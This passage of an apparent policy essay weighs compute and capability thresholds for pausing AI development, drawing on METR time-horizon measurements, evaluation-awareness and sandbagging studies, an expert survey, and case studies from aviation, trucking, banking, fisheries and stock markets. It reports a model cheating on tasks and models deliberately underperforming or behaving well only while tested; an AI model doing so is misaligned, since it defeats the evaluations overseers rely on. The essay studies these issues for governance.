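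If Epoch is right, a compute limit set between the two models would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker one, and let GPT-5 through. This is only one pair of models, and the compute figures are outside estimates. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to help train GPT-5, some of GPT-4.5's compute arguably counts toward GPT-5 as well, and a rule that counts each model separately would miss it.

Developers and customers can also use more compute when they run a model, by letting it reason for longer or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing compute thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on this kind of compute. In its example, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in a model that compensates by using more compute when it answers. The second model would fall well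 below the European threshold.

This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that returns level off unless researchers find ways to use the extra computation, so a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. It also points out that a threshold that included the compute used to run a model would depend on what people do with the model, which a regulator cannot determine in advance.

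*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) nevertheless argues for counting both training compute and the compute used to run models, which is reportedly about four times as large. But a simple total would mostly identify popular models. A chatbot that answers easy questions for 100 million people might use far more compute than a system working for a week on one cyberattack. Compute per task would track the danger better, but a developer cannot know how much compute others use per task once it has published a model.

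Perplexity, which Pachocki proposed for common limits, avoids one of these problems. It is closely related to loss, so it is one link further along Heim and Koessler's chain, and a more efficient training method cannot lower the perplexity at which a limit applies. But perplexity measures only prediction, so it would largely miss abilities that come from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. This may be why Pachocki wanted to combine it with other measurements.

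### One model, three readings

These problems are a reason to measure capabilities directly, and Koessler and colleagues would make capabilities the main trigger. One of the most widely used measures is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, has a model attempt them, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

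In June 2026, METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Cheating here means getting a passing score in a way the task did not allow. Counting these runs as successes rather than failures raises the time horizon.

Suppose a rule requires a developer to stop when a model's horizon reaches 40 hours, about one working week. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol triggers the rule depends on which of the three readings is used. On the first, its horizon is 28 percent of the limit, so work continues. On the second it is well past the limit, and on the third it is almost seven times the limit.

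The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. Ho and colleagues' trend implies that the horizon doubles every four to five months, so the choice of scoring method can change the reading as much as a year and a half to two years of progress would.

A safety margin could not absorb that much uncertainty. With readings off by a factor of 24, a doubling time of four months and quarterly checks, the earlier trigger formula gives a trigger at 2.5 percent of the limit. To protect a limit of 160 hours, or about a month's work, a developer would have to stop at four hours. Even the lowest reading of GPT-5.6 Sol is nearly three times that.

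How to score a cheated run depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to catch models that can carry out long projects reliably, a cheated run is weak evidence, because the model did not do the work. If the concern is a model that evades controls, a successful cheat may be more worrying than an honest success. Whoever writes the rule should choose the scoring method before testing, because afterwards the developer has every reason to choose the 11.3-hour figure and a worried regulator will choose the 270-hour one.

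The rule could also treat frequent cheating as a failed measurement, so that developers could not take the result as evidence of safety. If a model cheated in more than a set share of runs, the developer would have to treat the trigger as reached until someone fixed the test. This would stop some harmless work, but it would also give developers a reason to pay for better tests.

### Tests that a model can recognise

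A capability test is less useful if the model can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline and 50 percent for guessing.

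Recognising a test does harm only if the model then behaves differently. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while performing normally on harmless ones. This is evidence that models can hide an ability when told to, but not that they do so unprompted.

If a model deliberately failed tests of its abilities, the error would be harder to correct than that of a fuel gauge that always reads 5 percent too high. A more capable model is likely to be better at spotting tests and at failing them convincingly, so the results could become least reliable just as the model approaches the limit. Repeating the same test would not expose the problem. Testers can make evaluations look more like ordinary work, or train the model on similar tasks to reveal its abilities, but they cannot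 easily prove that they have found them all.

Models that can recognise a test are probably a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. Such a model can pass a test of whether it will misuse its access just by behaving well until the test ends. A rule that allows work to restart once a model has behaved safely in testing would be especially vulnerable to this.

### What experts preferred

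Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed experts about these choices in the autumn of 2024 and published the results in August 2025 as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The researchers came from the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part and 116 finished the survey. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

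| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Developers should pause if a model crosses a red line (an unacceptable capability, whatever the safeguards) | 1.27 |
| Nobody should use compute alone to judge a risk unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Developers should pause if they pass a capability threshold and lack adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Compute thresholds should pick out systems for closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
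| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Passing a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts disagreed more about whether to have compute thresholds at all than about any other statement. On the whole they favoured stops based on capabilities, but they worried that the limitations of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (a score of 1.21).

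Respondents from the private sector leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). But only 21.6 percent of respondents, or about 25 people, worked in the private sector, so this is weak evidence of what AI developers as a group think.

The survey has other weaknesses. More than half of those invited did not take part, and nearly half of those who gave a location lived in the United States or Britain. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were appropriate, which may have made thresholds seem more desirable. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper by Koessler and colleagues, whose layered scheme resembles the one that respondents endorsed. The team asked outside researchers to check the questions for bias, but people who rejected the whole approach had few ways to say so except in written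 comments. All the answers predate GPT-5 and METR's three readings.

### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

Supporters of compute limits can reply that a poor proxy is still useful if the law keeps correcting it, but a schedule fixed in advance is only as good as the estimate of progress behind it, and those estimates differ widely. Suppose a legislature lowers a threshold of 10^25 FLOP threefold every year, to 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. If the compute needed to reach a given ability, initially 10^25 FLOP, actually fell 16-fold a year, developers can reach that ability with one twenty-eighth of the permitted compute. If it fell only twofold a year, the law stops runs at less than half the compute that ability requires.

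An expert panel like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could correct the rate as evidence came in. But Barnett points out that if efficiency keeps improving, a single consumer chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, which would probably make compute limits unworkable. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold does not always need to fall as fast as efficiency improves, and could rise if better defences make the same ability less risky.

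Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts itself to cover a fixed percentile of each year's new models. Heim and Koessler mention a similar option, a threshold set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Either would keep the number of inspections manageable, but would track the frontier instead of the danger. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold tied to them would rise 25-fold in two years. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall ninefold over the same period, and a threshold that started at the right level for that ability would end up 225 times too high. Such a threshold can select the newest models for scrutiny, but it cannot serve as a fixed limit on what anyone may build.

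### Adding a second measure

The other remedy is to combine compute with a capability test, and the results depend heavily on how the two are combined. Suppose, with invented figures, that a compute threshold and a capability test each miss 30 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If regulators test only the models that exceed the compute threshold, as in Heim and Koessler's filter, they catch 49 percent of the dangerous models, because both measures must flag a model. If either measure is enough to require action, they catch 91 percent, but the share of harmless models they wrongly flag rises from 1 percent to 19 percent.

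The AI Act already lets either measure trigger its duties. A 19 percent rate of false alarms is high for a mandatory stop. A rule could reduce the disruption from false alarms by having either measure trigger a declaration and outside testing within a few weeks, with training suspended only if the testers cannot rule out the danger.

The 91 percent figure also assumes that the two measures fail independently, which is doubtful. If both miss the same models, the second adds little protection. A small model that gained most of its ability after pretraining would fall below the compute threshold, and it might also evade the second check if it had learned to recognise tests.

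Hooker proposes combining several measures into a single risk index. Averaging them could let a low score in one area hide a dangerous score in another. For example, Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on one involving images. A developer watching only the overall score could miss a model with unusual skill in cyberattacks. A limit meant to prevent a particular harm therefore needs a separate test for that harm.

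Regulators could also test a random sample of models below the compute threshold. This would cost much less than testing them all, and it would show how often the threshold misses dangerous models. If dangerous abilities began to appear in the sample, regulators would have direct evidence that the threshold was too high, without waiting for researchers to agree on the rate of algorithmic progress.

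## Field experiments and statistics from other industries

A limit that tracks the danger well still fails to protect people if those bound by it ignore it, or obey it in a way that creates another danger. Researchers and auditors have measured how people behaved under such rules in several industries. The cases range from a randomised trial with airline captains to a stock-market rule that lasted four days.

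### Captains who knew the airline was counting

In 2014, Virgin Atlantic let three economists run an eight-month experiment on all 335 of its eligible captains. Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2018), in *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, tested whether ordinary management methods would change how experienced professionals use fuel. They took three measurements from aircraft data:

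- Before take-off, a captain should adjust the fuel load for the aircraft's final weight, then again for the weight of any fuel added. A captain passed if the load was no more than 200 kilograms above the calculated amount.
- In the air, a captain passed by burning no more fuel than the updated flight plan projected.
- After landing, a captain passed by shutting down at least one engine while taxiing to the gate.

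The economists randomly divided the captains into four groups. The first knew only that the airline was recording their behaviour. The second also received a monthly report of their results. The third received the report and personal targets, set 25 percentage points above their own past record and capped at 90 percent of flights. The fourth had the same targets, and the airline gave £10 to charity for each one they met in a month. The results did not affect any captain's pay.

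| Behaviour | Share of flights before the trial | Change once captains knew of the recording | Further change with personal targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate fuel load | 42% | +3.3 points | +2.5 points |
| Efficient flight | 31% | +13.2 points | +4.7 points |
| Engine off while taxiing | 34% | +3.8 points | +8.8 points |

Knowing about the recording had a large effect on how captains flew, even though they faced no consequences for doing badly. Targets helped most with taxiing. Their effect on fuel loading was statistically significant only when the economists pooled both groups that had targets. The charitable donations added nothing to the effect of the targets.

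Gosnell and colleagues estimate that the airline saved 7,769 tonnes of fuel, worth $6.1 million. Only 1,355 tonnes, about a sixth, comes from comparing the randomised groups. The rest comes from comparing captains with their own earlier records, because the unions and the airline insisted on telling every captain about the study. The economists adjusted for weather, routes and other factors, but something else may have changed at the same time. In the six months after the trial, captains in the first group still loaded fuel and flew more efficiently than before. They may have formed a habit or thought the airline was still watching.

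The trial provides almost no evidence about fuel reserves. It encouraged captains to carry and burn less fuel, and a captain who loaded too little would have passed the loading test. Virgin Atlantic reported no fuel-related safety incidents, but the economists had no detailed safety data and acknowledge they could not check for subtle changes in risk-taking. They used the amount of fuel on board at landing to calculate savings, and the same kind of data could show how often jets landed close to their final reserve, with and without targets.

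Even that comparison would need many more flights than the roughly 12,900 in the trial. If a jet normally lands below its reserve once in 100,000 flights (an invented rate), the trial would most likely have recorded no such landing even if the targets had tripled that rate.

The captains also had an easier choice than an AI developer near a limit, because their effort saved their employer money, while a developer that stops loses money. The trial still gives some support to automatic logs such as those Dean and Larsen propose for compute, since recording behaviour may change it even without a penalty. It can't show whether a log would restrain a company with billions of dollars at stake.

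### Truck drivers who kept to their hours and hurried

Federal rules limit American truck drivers' working hours, but most of those who haul freight between states for hire are paid according to how much they deliver, so they lose income when they obey the limit. Many used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. On 18 December 2017 the government began requiring nearly all of them to use electronic logging devices, and on 1 April 2018 it increased the penalties for driving without one. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

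Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested this prediction with data from four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable truck crash between January 2017 and September 2018. The devices were not randomly assigned. As a comparison group, they used a few very large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier and so had little reason to change when the mandate began.

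Drivers did obey the hours limit more often after the mandate. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MHL News, reports that inspectors found intentional violations in 10.6 percent of checks on independent owner-operators before the mandate, 8.0 percent once it began and 6.0 percent after penalties increased. Part of the second fall may have come from drivers who bought a device only when penalties rose. The three researchers suggest that the remaining violators kept breaking the rule because inspections were rare, which is consistent with the obedience condition described earlier.

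Crashes did not fall as expected. In the first eight months of 2018, independent owner-operators had 11.6 percent more accidents a week than in the same period of 2017, while the largest carriers had slightly fewer. Inspectors also recorded more violations for speeding, frequent lane changes and following too closely. Among owner-operators, these violations rose 43 percent, from 248 to 356 a week, compared with 6.5 percent for large carriers. The published study puts the rise for single-truck carriers at 26 percent.

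Balthrop explained to Lockridge (2022), in *ELD Mandate*, that drivers have a reason to rush if a dashboard device tells them they must stop driving in 20 minutes. A driver 22 miles from the destination would arrive two minutes too late at 60 miles an hour, but just in time at 66. Criminologists call this offence displacement, meaning that people replace a monitored offence with an unmonitored one.

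It is less certain how far the devices themselves caused more dangerous driving. An industry analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* argues that speeding has fallen because many logging systems also let managers see how fast a truck is going. He does not dispute the finding on crashes. Crash counts are an imprecise measure of how truckers drive, because other drivers' actions account for more than half of the multi-vehicle crashes involving tractor-trailers and similar trucks, according to the National Academies. FreightWaves' *DOT* reports that the Department of Transportation also concluded that confounding factors made the safety effect hard to assess. The study shows convincingly that compliance improved. It provides reasonably good evidence that crashes did not fall, and weaker evidence that they rose because drivers hurried.

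Something similar could happen under the waiting periods that Amodei and others propose for new AI models, since a company that can take fewer steps a year has a reason to make each one larger. If it did, an inspector who checked only the dates would still find that it had complied.

The devices were also easier to manipulate than their supporters had hoped. Manufacturers could certify their own products, so some devices that did not meet the federal requirements got onto the approved list, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*. CCJ's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting after logs-tampering craze* (2025) reports that the regulator announced a complete overhaul of its vetting after reports of blatant tampering and fraud. The regulator removed 38 devices from the list in 2025, over 80 percent more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on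 non-compliant ELD vendors*. An AI developer that designs and certifies its own capability tests has the same opportunity to approve a model that does not meet the requirements.

In a related scheme, trucking companies can ask the regulator to exclude certain crashes from their safety scores if the companies could not have prevented them. Large carriers have benefited most from this right. Lockridge reports that carriers with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 763 of their 8,291 crashes, or 9.2 percent, while carriers with a single truck disputed 23 of 15,935, or 0.1 percent. In a separate study, Scott and Balthrop found that the scheme made large firms look 25 percent safer relative to independent drivers but did not make the scores any better at predicting future crashes. The AI Act likewise lets a developer argue that its model is an exception, and the companies with the most lawyers will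 probably use that right most.

### Bank triggers that came too late

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2010 was the first severe test of the American rule that forces regulators to act as a bank's capital falls. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Bank Regulation* (2011). Between January 2006 and September 2010, the capital of 569 banks fell below the level that triggers restrictions.

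| Position in September 2010 | Number of banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still open, but undercapitalised or on the regulators' list of problem banks | 223 |
| Merged or dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open, adequately capitalised and off the problem list | 30 |

All 270 failures caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first reaching a trigger, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that going through the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percent of assets, a difference that could have been due to chance.

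The law's last trigger leaves a margin of 2 percent of assets, which was far too small because the median loss to the fund was nearly 14 times that. A bank's capital is often the last figure to deteriorate, since its accounts can look healthy for some time after borrowers start missing payments. Nearly half of the failed banks that went through the process spent no more than two quarters below the first trigger.

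Regulators had more than 80 percent of the failed banks on a watch list before they failed, for over a year on average. They already had the power to act at that stage, but in many cases they did nothing or waited until the last days before the bank reached a trigger or failed. This is evidence against the argument that experts with good information will act in time if a rule leaves them free to choose, and against relying on one late trigger to make up for their hesitation.

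GAO found that bad loans and a shortage of assets that a bank could sell quickly gave earlier warning than capital did. It recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and 23 of the 29 experts it surveyed wanted some change to the rule. For AI, a count of serious incidents would, like bank capital, give late warning, because the harm would already have begun. Planned training compute gives much earlier warning, and a rule that used it as a first filter could also penalise a regulator that failed to investigate.

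The figures probably make the bank rule look less useful than it was. According to federal officials, banks often hold extra capital to stay well above the triggers. Those that succeeded are not among the 569. Officials also said that the 90-day deadline for closing a bank gave potential buyers time to inspect it, which led to higher bids. State regulators, who often face strong pressure to give a bank more time, could point to a federal law that required the closure. Nobody knows how large the losses would have been in the same crisis without the rule.

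The record also covers mostly small banks. The median bank that failed after reaching a trigger had $263 million in assets. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely to receive financial help or extra time. A leading AI developer with government customers and many business users would be more like a large bank in this respect, so the closure of 270 mostly small banks is weak evidence that a regulator would stop such a developer.

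### Catch limits that ministers set for their own fleets

Each year, ministers from European Union countries set limits on how much of each fish stock their boats may catch. Scientists advise them on what the stock can bear. Carpenter reports in *Landing the blame* that the limits set between 2001 and 2015 averaged 20 percent above this advice. Saving Seafood reports that the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, counted 55 of 120 limits above the advice for 2019.

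In such cases a boat can obey its quota and still help to deplete the stock, because the ministers have already set the limit above the scientific advice. FishSec's *EU Fisheries Council decision on TAC and quotas for 2025* (2024) gives two examples. Scientists advised a catch of 872 tonnes of pollack for 2025, and the ministers agreed on 1,199 tonnes, 38 percent more. For cod in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, scientists advised no catch, but the ministers allowed 72 tonnes of bycatch, meaning fish that boats catch while after other species. The practical defence of the bycatch allowance is that a limit of zero might force boats to stop fishing for plentiful species that swim with the cod.

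Small concessions can add up to a large loss even when no single decision looks reckless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fish stock grows by 20 percent a year before fishing, and that scientists recommend catching exactly that growth. If ministers always allow 20 percent more than the advice, boats take 24 percent of the stock and it shrinks by 4 percent a year. After ten years, about a third of the fish are gone.

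European catch limits may have moved closer to scientific advice since then. The European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities for 2026* (2025) puts 81 percent of the limits for the Atlantic and the waters between Denmark, Norway and Sweden at sustainable levels. That figure does not show how much the limits have improved since 2019, because it covers only stocks that the European Union manages alone, and the two counts may use different standards. World Fishing reports that the ministers' meeting also ended without a 2026 limit for Atlantic mackerel. FishSec campaigns for lower catches, while the Commission has an interest in presenting the agreement as a success. But anyone can check a quota against the published advice, so a quota that departs from it is easier to detect than a falsified logbook.

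The United States gives its decision-makers less discretion. Under the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main federal fisheries law, a regional council may not set an annual limit above the level its scientific advisers recommend, and managers can close a fishery mid-season when the catch reaches its limit. This comparison covers only how the two systems are designed, not whether American stocks are healthier or American boats report their catches more honestly.

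Several AI proposals would let someone revise a threshold as methods change. The European experience suggests separating the people who estimate the danger from those who answer to the industry, disclosing any departure from the estimate, and limiting how far the final threshold may exceed it. Without such a limit, a legislature could keep a mandatory stop in force for years while raising the threshold each time a developer came near it.

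### Traders who expected a halt

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to stop trading when prices fall quickly, to give investors time to think. China introduced one on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. If the main index moved 5 percent, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and at 7 percent it would stop for the rest of the day. The index reached the first threshold that day at about 13:13, according to the CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016). When trading resumed, the index fell further and soon reached the second.

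Three days later, China's stock market was open for only 29 minutes, according to CISI's *Circuit breakers*. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker the same day, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

The exchanges halted trading as planned, and no trader could ask for a waiver. The suspected problem was how people traded before a halt. Suppose a fund needs to raise cash today and the market is down 4 percent. If trading were certain to continue, the fund could wait for a better price. But if trading will stop once the market is down 5 percent, waiting may leave the fund unable to sell, so it sells at once and pushes the market closer to the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

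A circuit breaker's effect on a falling market is hard to measure, because a market close to the threshold is already falling fast and might have kept falling anyway. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) therefore used a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker. With the circuit breaker, trading surged and prices swung more sharply as they approached the threshold, which made a halt more likely. They found that market data supported these predictions.

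*Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?*, however, found no magnet effect between the 5 and 7 percent thresholds in price data from within the Chinese trading days. This does not rule out a rush towards the first threshold. In *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, Xiang and Lu (2023) analysed more than 30 million observations from China's four halts and described the true effects of circuit breakers as still controversial. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, markets reach these thresholds so rarely that researchers rely heavily on models, which have also produced mixed results.

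The Chinese case shows that such a rule can fail even when everyone obeys it. It gives only moderate support to the earlier prediction that AI developers would rush to start large training runs before an expected halt, because traders can react within seconds, while a developer needs months to prepare a large run. The risk of a rush probably also depends on whether one developer's results can halt the others. In a market, everyone's sales move the single index that halts trading for everyone. Similarly, a rule that halted all AI developers when any one of them reached a capability threshold would give each a reason to hurry while it still could. If the rule halted only the developer whose model reached the threshold, rivals' progress would not bring a developer's own halt closer.

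### What the obeyed limits had in common

Three features might explain why people obeyed some limits and evaded or loosened others: automatic measurement, an outside enforcer, and little room to renegotiate.

| Case | Source of the reading | Who could loosen the limit | Was it obeyed? | Did the danger fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captains' fuel use | Aircraft data | Nobody had set a binding limit | Not applicable | Unknown |
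| Truck drivers' hours | Device in the cab | Federal regulator | More often than before | Crashes did not fall |
| Bank capital | The bank's accounts | Two agencies, for 90 days at a time | Regulators closed many small banks | Losses remained large |
| European catches | Scientists' estimates of the stock | Ministers, every year | Ministers often exceeded the advice | Unclear |
| Chinese trading halts | Market index | Financial regulator | Yes, for four days | The halts may have sped up selling |

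The trucking study is the best evidence for automatic measurement and outside enforcement, because the hours limit stayed broadly the same while first the recording and then the penalties changed, and violations fell after each change. The captains' trial also supports measurement, but it involved no binding limit.

The case for restricting renegotiation is weaker and rests mainly on European fisheries. European governments also differ from American ones in many other ways, and nobody has run the same fishery under both systems. In China, it may have helped that the regulator could withdraw the rule, since the thresholds seem to have been badly placed. A rule probably needs some way to correct a bad threshold, ideally one that the organisation facing the stop cannot start on its own.

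Three of the features often occur together, and five industries are too few to separate their effects. These cases are also a small selection of the limits that governments and companies have set, and the best-documented rules may not be typical. The cases give reason to prefer outside measurement and enforcement, but they don't show how much either would reduce the danger from AI.

All five also gave the people in charge repeated chances to learn. Markets open every day, and inspectors stop millions of trucks. China took four days to see that something was wrong with its circuit breaker, and the American truck regulator took eight years to overhaul how it approves logging devices. But an AI developer might reach an extreme capability threshold only once. A rule for AI would therefore benefit from lower triggers that developers reach regularly and can obey at little expense, so that regulators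 find out whether developers report their readings honestly before a stop becomes expensive.

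## Accident investigations and pilot surveys

Statistics on truck inspections or bank closures show how often people kept to a limit, but not what they knew and wanted as they approached it. Accident investigators can often reconstruct this minute by minute from flight data, radio calls and interviews.

### Refused before the trigger, accepted after it

On 3 October 2025, a Ryanair flight left Pisa for Prestwick, near Glasgow, with 171 passengers and six crew. Storm Amy was crossing Scotland, and Ryanair had warned its crews about it the day before, according to Tothemaonline's *Πανικός σε πτήση*. The pilots loaded two tons of extra fuel, according to LBC's *Ryanair plane narrowly escaped disaster after landing with just three minutes left*. They chose Manchester as their preferred alternate airport because its forecast was better than Glasgow's. *Ryanair 737 lands with just minutes of fuel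 after three go-arounds* (Haynes, 2026) describes what followed, based on the September 2026 report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB).

On the first approach, at 264 feet, an onboard system warned of windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. The captain broke off the landing and climbed away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. The crew circled until another 737 had landed. Before the second attempt, they told air traffic control that if it failed they would go straight to Manchester. They kept to this plan when another warning came at about 50 feet, but Manchester refused to take them.

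Nobody gave the pilots a reason, according to Tothemaonline. They discussed declaring a MAYDAY so they could go to Manchester anyway, but agreed that their situation did not yet meet the threshold for an emergency. They asked for Edinburgh instead and waited five minutes for an answer. Dagens PS's *Ryanair-plan landade med nästan tomma tankar efter kommunikationsmiss* reports that Edinburgh's forecast did not warn of windshear, though it noted that other aircraft had broken off landings there.

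At Edinburgh a third warning sounded, at 745 feet. After that go-around the tanks held 2,164 kilograms of fuel. Flying to Manchester would burn 1,801 kilograms and the final reserve for this flight was 1,101, so the jet needed 2,902 to arrive with its reserve intact and was already 738 short. The pilots expected to land at Manchester with 500 to 700 kilograms, until the flight computer forecast 300. The captain declared MAYDAY FUEL, and controllers cleared the flight to Manchester immediately, according to Infobae. It landed with 363 kilograms, a third of its final reserve. The investigators thought it unlikely that the jet could have completed another go-around.

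The emergency declaration meant that Manchester could not turn the aircraft away for lack of room. An airport may refuse an ordinary diversion if it lacks room, even when the flight plan names it as the alternate. Only a declared emergency guarantees that it will accept the aircraft, as AAIB's *Boeing 787-8, G-TUIB* (2025) explains when discussing an earlier flight.

The investigators concluded that Manchester should have accepted the first request too. The airport had already taken 19 diversions that day, and its procedures left the decision to its Airfield Control office. That office told air traffic control that the handling agent, a company that services parked aircraft, could not take the flight. The agent had no authority to decide this, and the investigators could not establish how the refusal came about.

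The pilots' claim to a place at Manchester was weakest when they were being most cautious, and by the time nobody could refuse them, they could no longer get there with their reserve intact. A lower trigger that entitled a captain to a prompt answer, with a reason for any refusal, might have exposed the mistake while the jet had more fuel. An AI developer would also need something in return for reporting a worrying test result early, such as quick access to outside testers, because otherwise it has little reason to report anything until it must.

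The captain deliberately passed the limit for safety reasons. Another attempt at Edinburgh would have preserved the reserve if it succeeded, but a fourth windshear warning might have left too little fuel to go around again. The crew did not consider Newcastle, which was closer than Manchester. The investigators connected this with high workload and stress over the falling fuel, according to Volny's *Letadlu Ryanairu po třech nezdařených přistáních téměř došlo palivo*. They also thought the pilots' initial preference for Manchester may have influenced them. A plan made in advance had helped the crew leave Prestwick, but it may later have kept them from noticing a better option.

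Press reports soon after the flight put the remaining fuel at about 220 kilograms, or six minutes' worth, as in AVweb's *Ryanair Flight Lands With Six Minutes of Fuel Remaining*. Investigators later put it at 363 kilograms, enough for about ten minutes at the rate used to calculate the final reserve, roughly 37 kilograms a minute. At go-around power, however, the engines burned about 120 kilograms a minute, which is why some later headlines said three minutes. At that power, even a full 30-minute reserve lasts only about nine minutes. A margin that is ample at the normal rate of use can therefore be small in the emergency it is meant for, just as the trigger formula described earlier fails when growth speeds up.

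### An emergency call that did not clear the way

In December 2023, a Boeing 787 (G-TUIB) carrying 291 passengers from Cancun reached Manchester in high winds. The crew had loaded 984 kilograms of extra fuel, enough for about 15 minutes, although the aircraft had room for much more. The AAIB attributes this to a misread forecast, which led the crew to think the wind would ease after six in the morning. It also notes that airlines generally try to carry no more fuel than necessary, because the extra weight makes the aircraft burn more.

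Seven aircraft were already waiting to land, and the controller could not say how long the delay would be. The crew of the 787 decided early to divert to East Midlands, their planned alternate, but a controller there told them that the airport could not take an aircraft of that size. Five minutes later, a colleague learned from a different office that it could. When the controller tried to pass this on, nobody answered, and a minute later the crew had clearance for Birmingham, where the wind blew more across the runway.

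The aircraft set off with 4,100 kilograms of fuel, 734 more than the minimum for the trip, and the crew reported that they would be on minimum fuel. At 240 feet above Birmingham, they too received a windshear warning and had to go around. Before the warning, they could expect to land with nearly 2,700 kilograms, well above their final reserve of 1,911. Another circuit, even at the controller's estimate of 25 nautical miles, would have left them with only about 1,650. Their expected landing fuel had dropped in a single step below the reserve, which was the trigger for declaring an emergency, and the crew declared MAYDAY FUEL as they climbed away.

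The next controller was handling a lot of traffic and put another aircraft ahead of the 787 because that aircraft was already on his frequency, even though a colleague beside him had told him about the emergency. The 787 flew 53 nautical miles instead of 25, burned about 400 kilograms of fuel on the extra distance, and landed with 1,250 kilograms left. The crew had not repeated the word MAYDAY on the controller's frequency, so other pilots listening there did not know about the emergency.

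| | Flight from Pisa, 2025 | G-TUIB, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fuel loaded | About 2,000 kg | 984 kg |
| Final reserve | 1,101 kg | 1,911 kg |
| Fuel at the last go-around | 2,164 kg | 2,700 kg |
| Fuel on landing | 363 kg | 1,250 kg |
| Share of the reserve left | 33% | 65% |

Both crews declared when the rule required it, and much of the trouble arose among the people who received their calls. Two airports turned away aircraft that they could have taken, apparently because their own offices communicated poorly. At Birmingham, the declaration entitled the crew to priority, but a busy controller did not give it to them. East Midlands afterwards made a single office responsible for telling controllers which aircraft the airport can accept, and Birmingham told its controllers to rearrange other traffic around an emergency. A government office that receives AI declarations would need to settle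 such details before the first one arrives.

The procedure can also work as intended. In July 2022, the crew of a Qantas 737 approaching Perth learned that delays were much longer than the published estimate, and they did not have enough fuel to wait. They declared a fuel MAYDAY, controllers gave them priority, and they landed with the final reserve intact, according to ATSB's *Fuel Mayday declaration involving Boeing 737-838, VH-VZO, abeam Wave Rock, Western Australia* (2023).

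An alternate airport is a poor backup if the problem that closes the destination also affects the alternate. RNSA's *Final report TF-FIP fuel emergency at MAN on February 23rd 2017* describes a Boeing 757 whose crew tried to land at Manchester and then at Liverpool before declaring an emergency. In the two storms of 2023 and 2025, high winds also struck neighbouring airports, and diverted aircraft competed for space at those still open. A fuel reserve calculated for a single aircraft with one problem does not allow for other aircraft needing the same runway.

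### Crews that did not declare

In January 1990, Avianca flight 52 from Colombia ran out of fuel near New York, and 73 of the 158 people on board died. Bad weather had backed up traffic along the east coast, and controllers had kept the Boeing 707 in holding patterns for about an hour and a quarter. The crew asked for "priority" and said they could hold for only about five more minutes, but they never declared an emergency.

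After a failed approach, the captain told the first officer to tell the controller they were in an emergency. The first officer instead told the controller that they were running out of fuel. The controller planned a wide turn back to the runway and asked whether this was fine for their fuel. The first officer replied, "I guess so," and the engines stopped a few minutes later.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed the crew for managing their fuel badly and failing to declare an emergency. It also listed the lack of standard terms for low fuel as a contributing cause. A controller could take "priority" to mean anything from a preference to a disaster. The standard phrases in today's three-step fuel procedure came more than two decades later.

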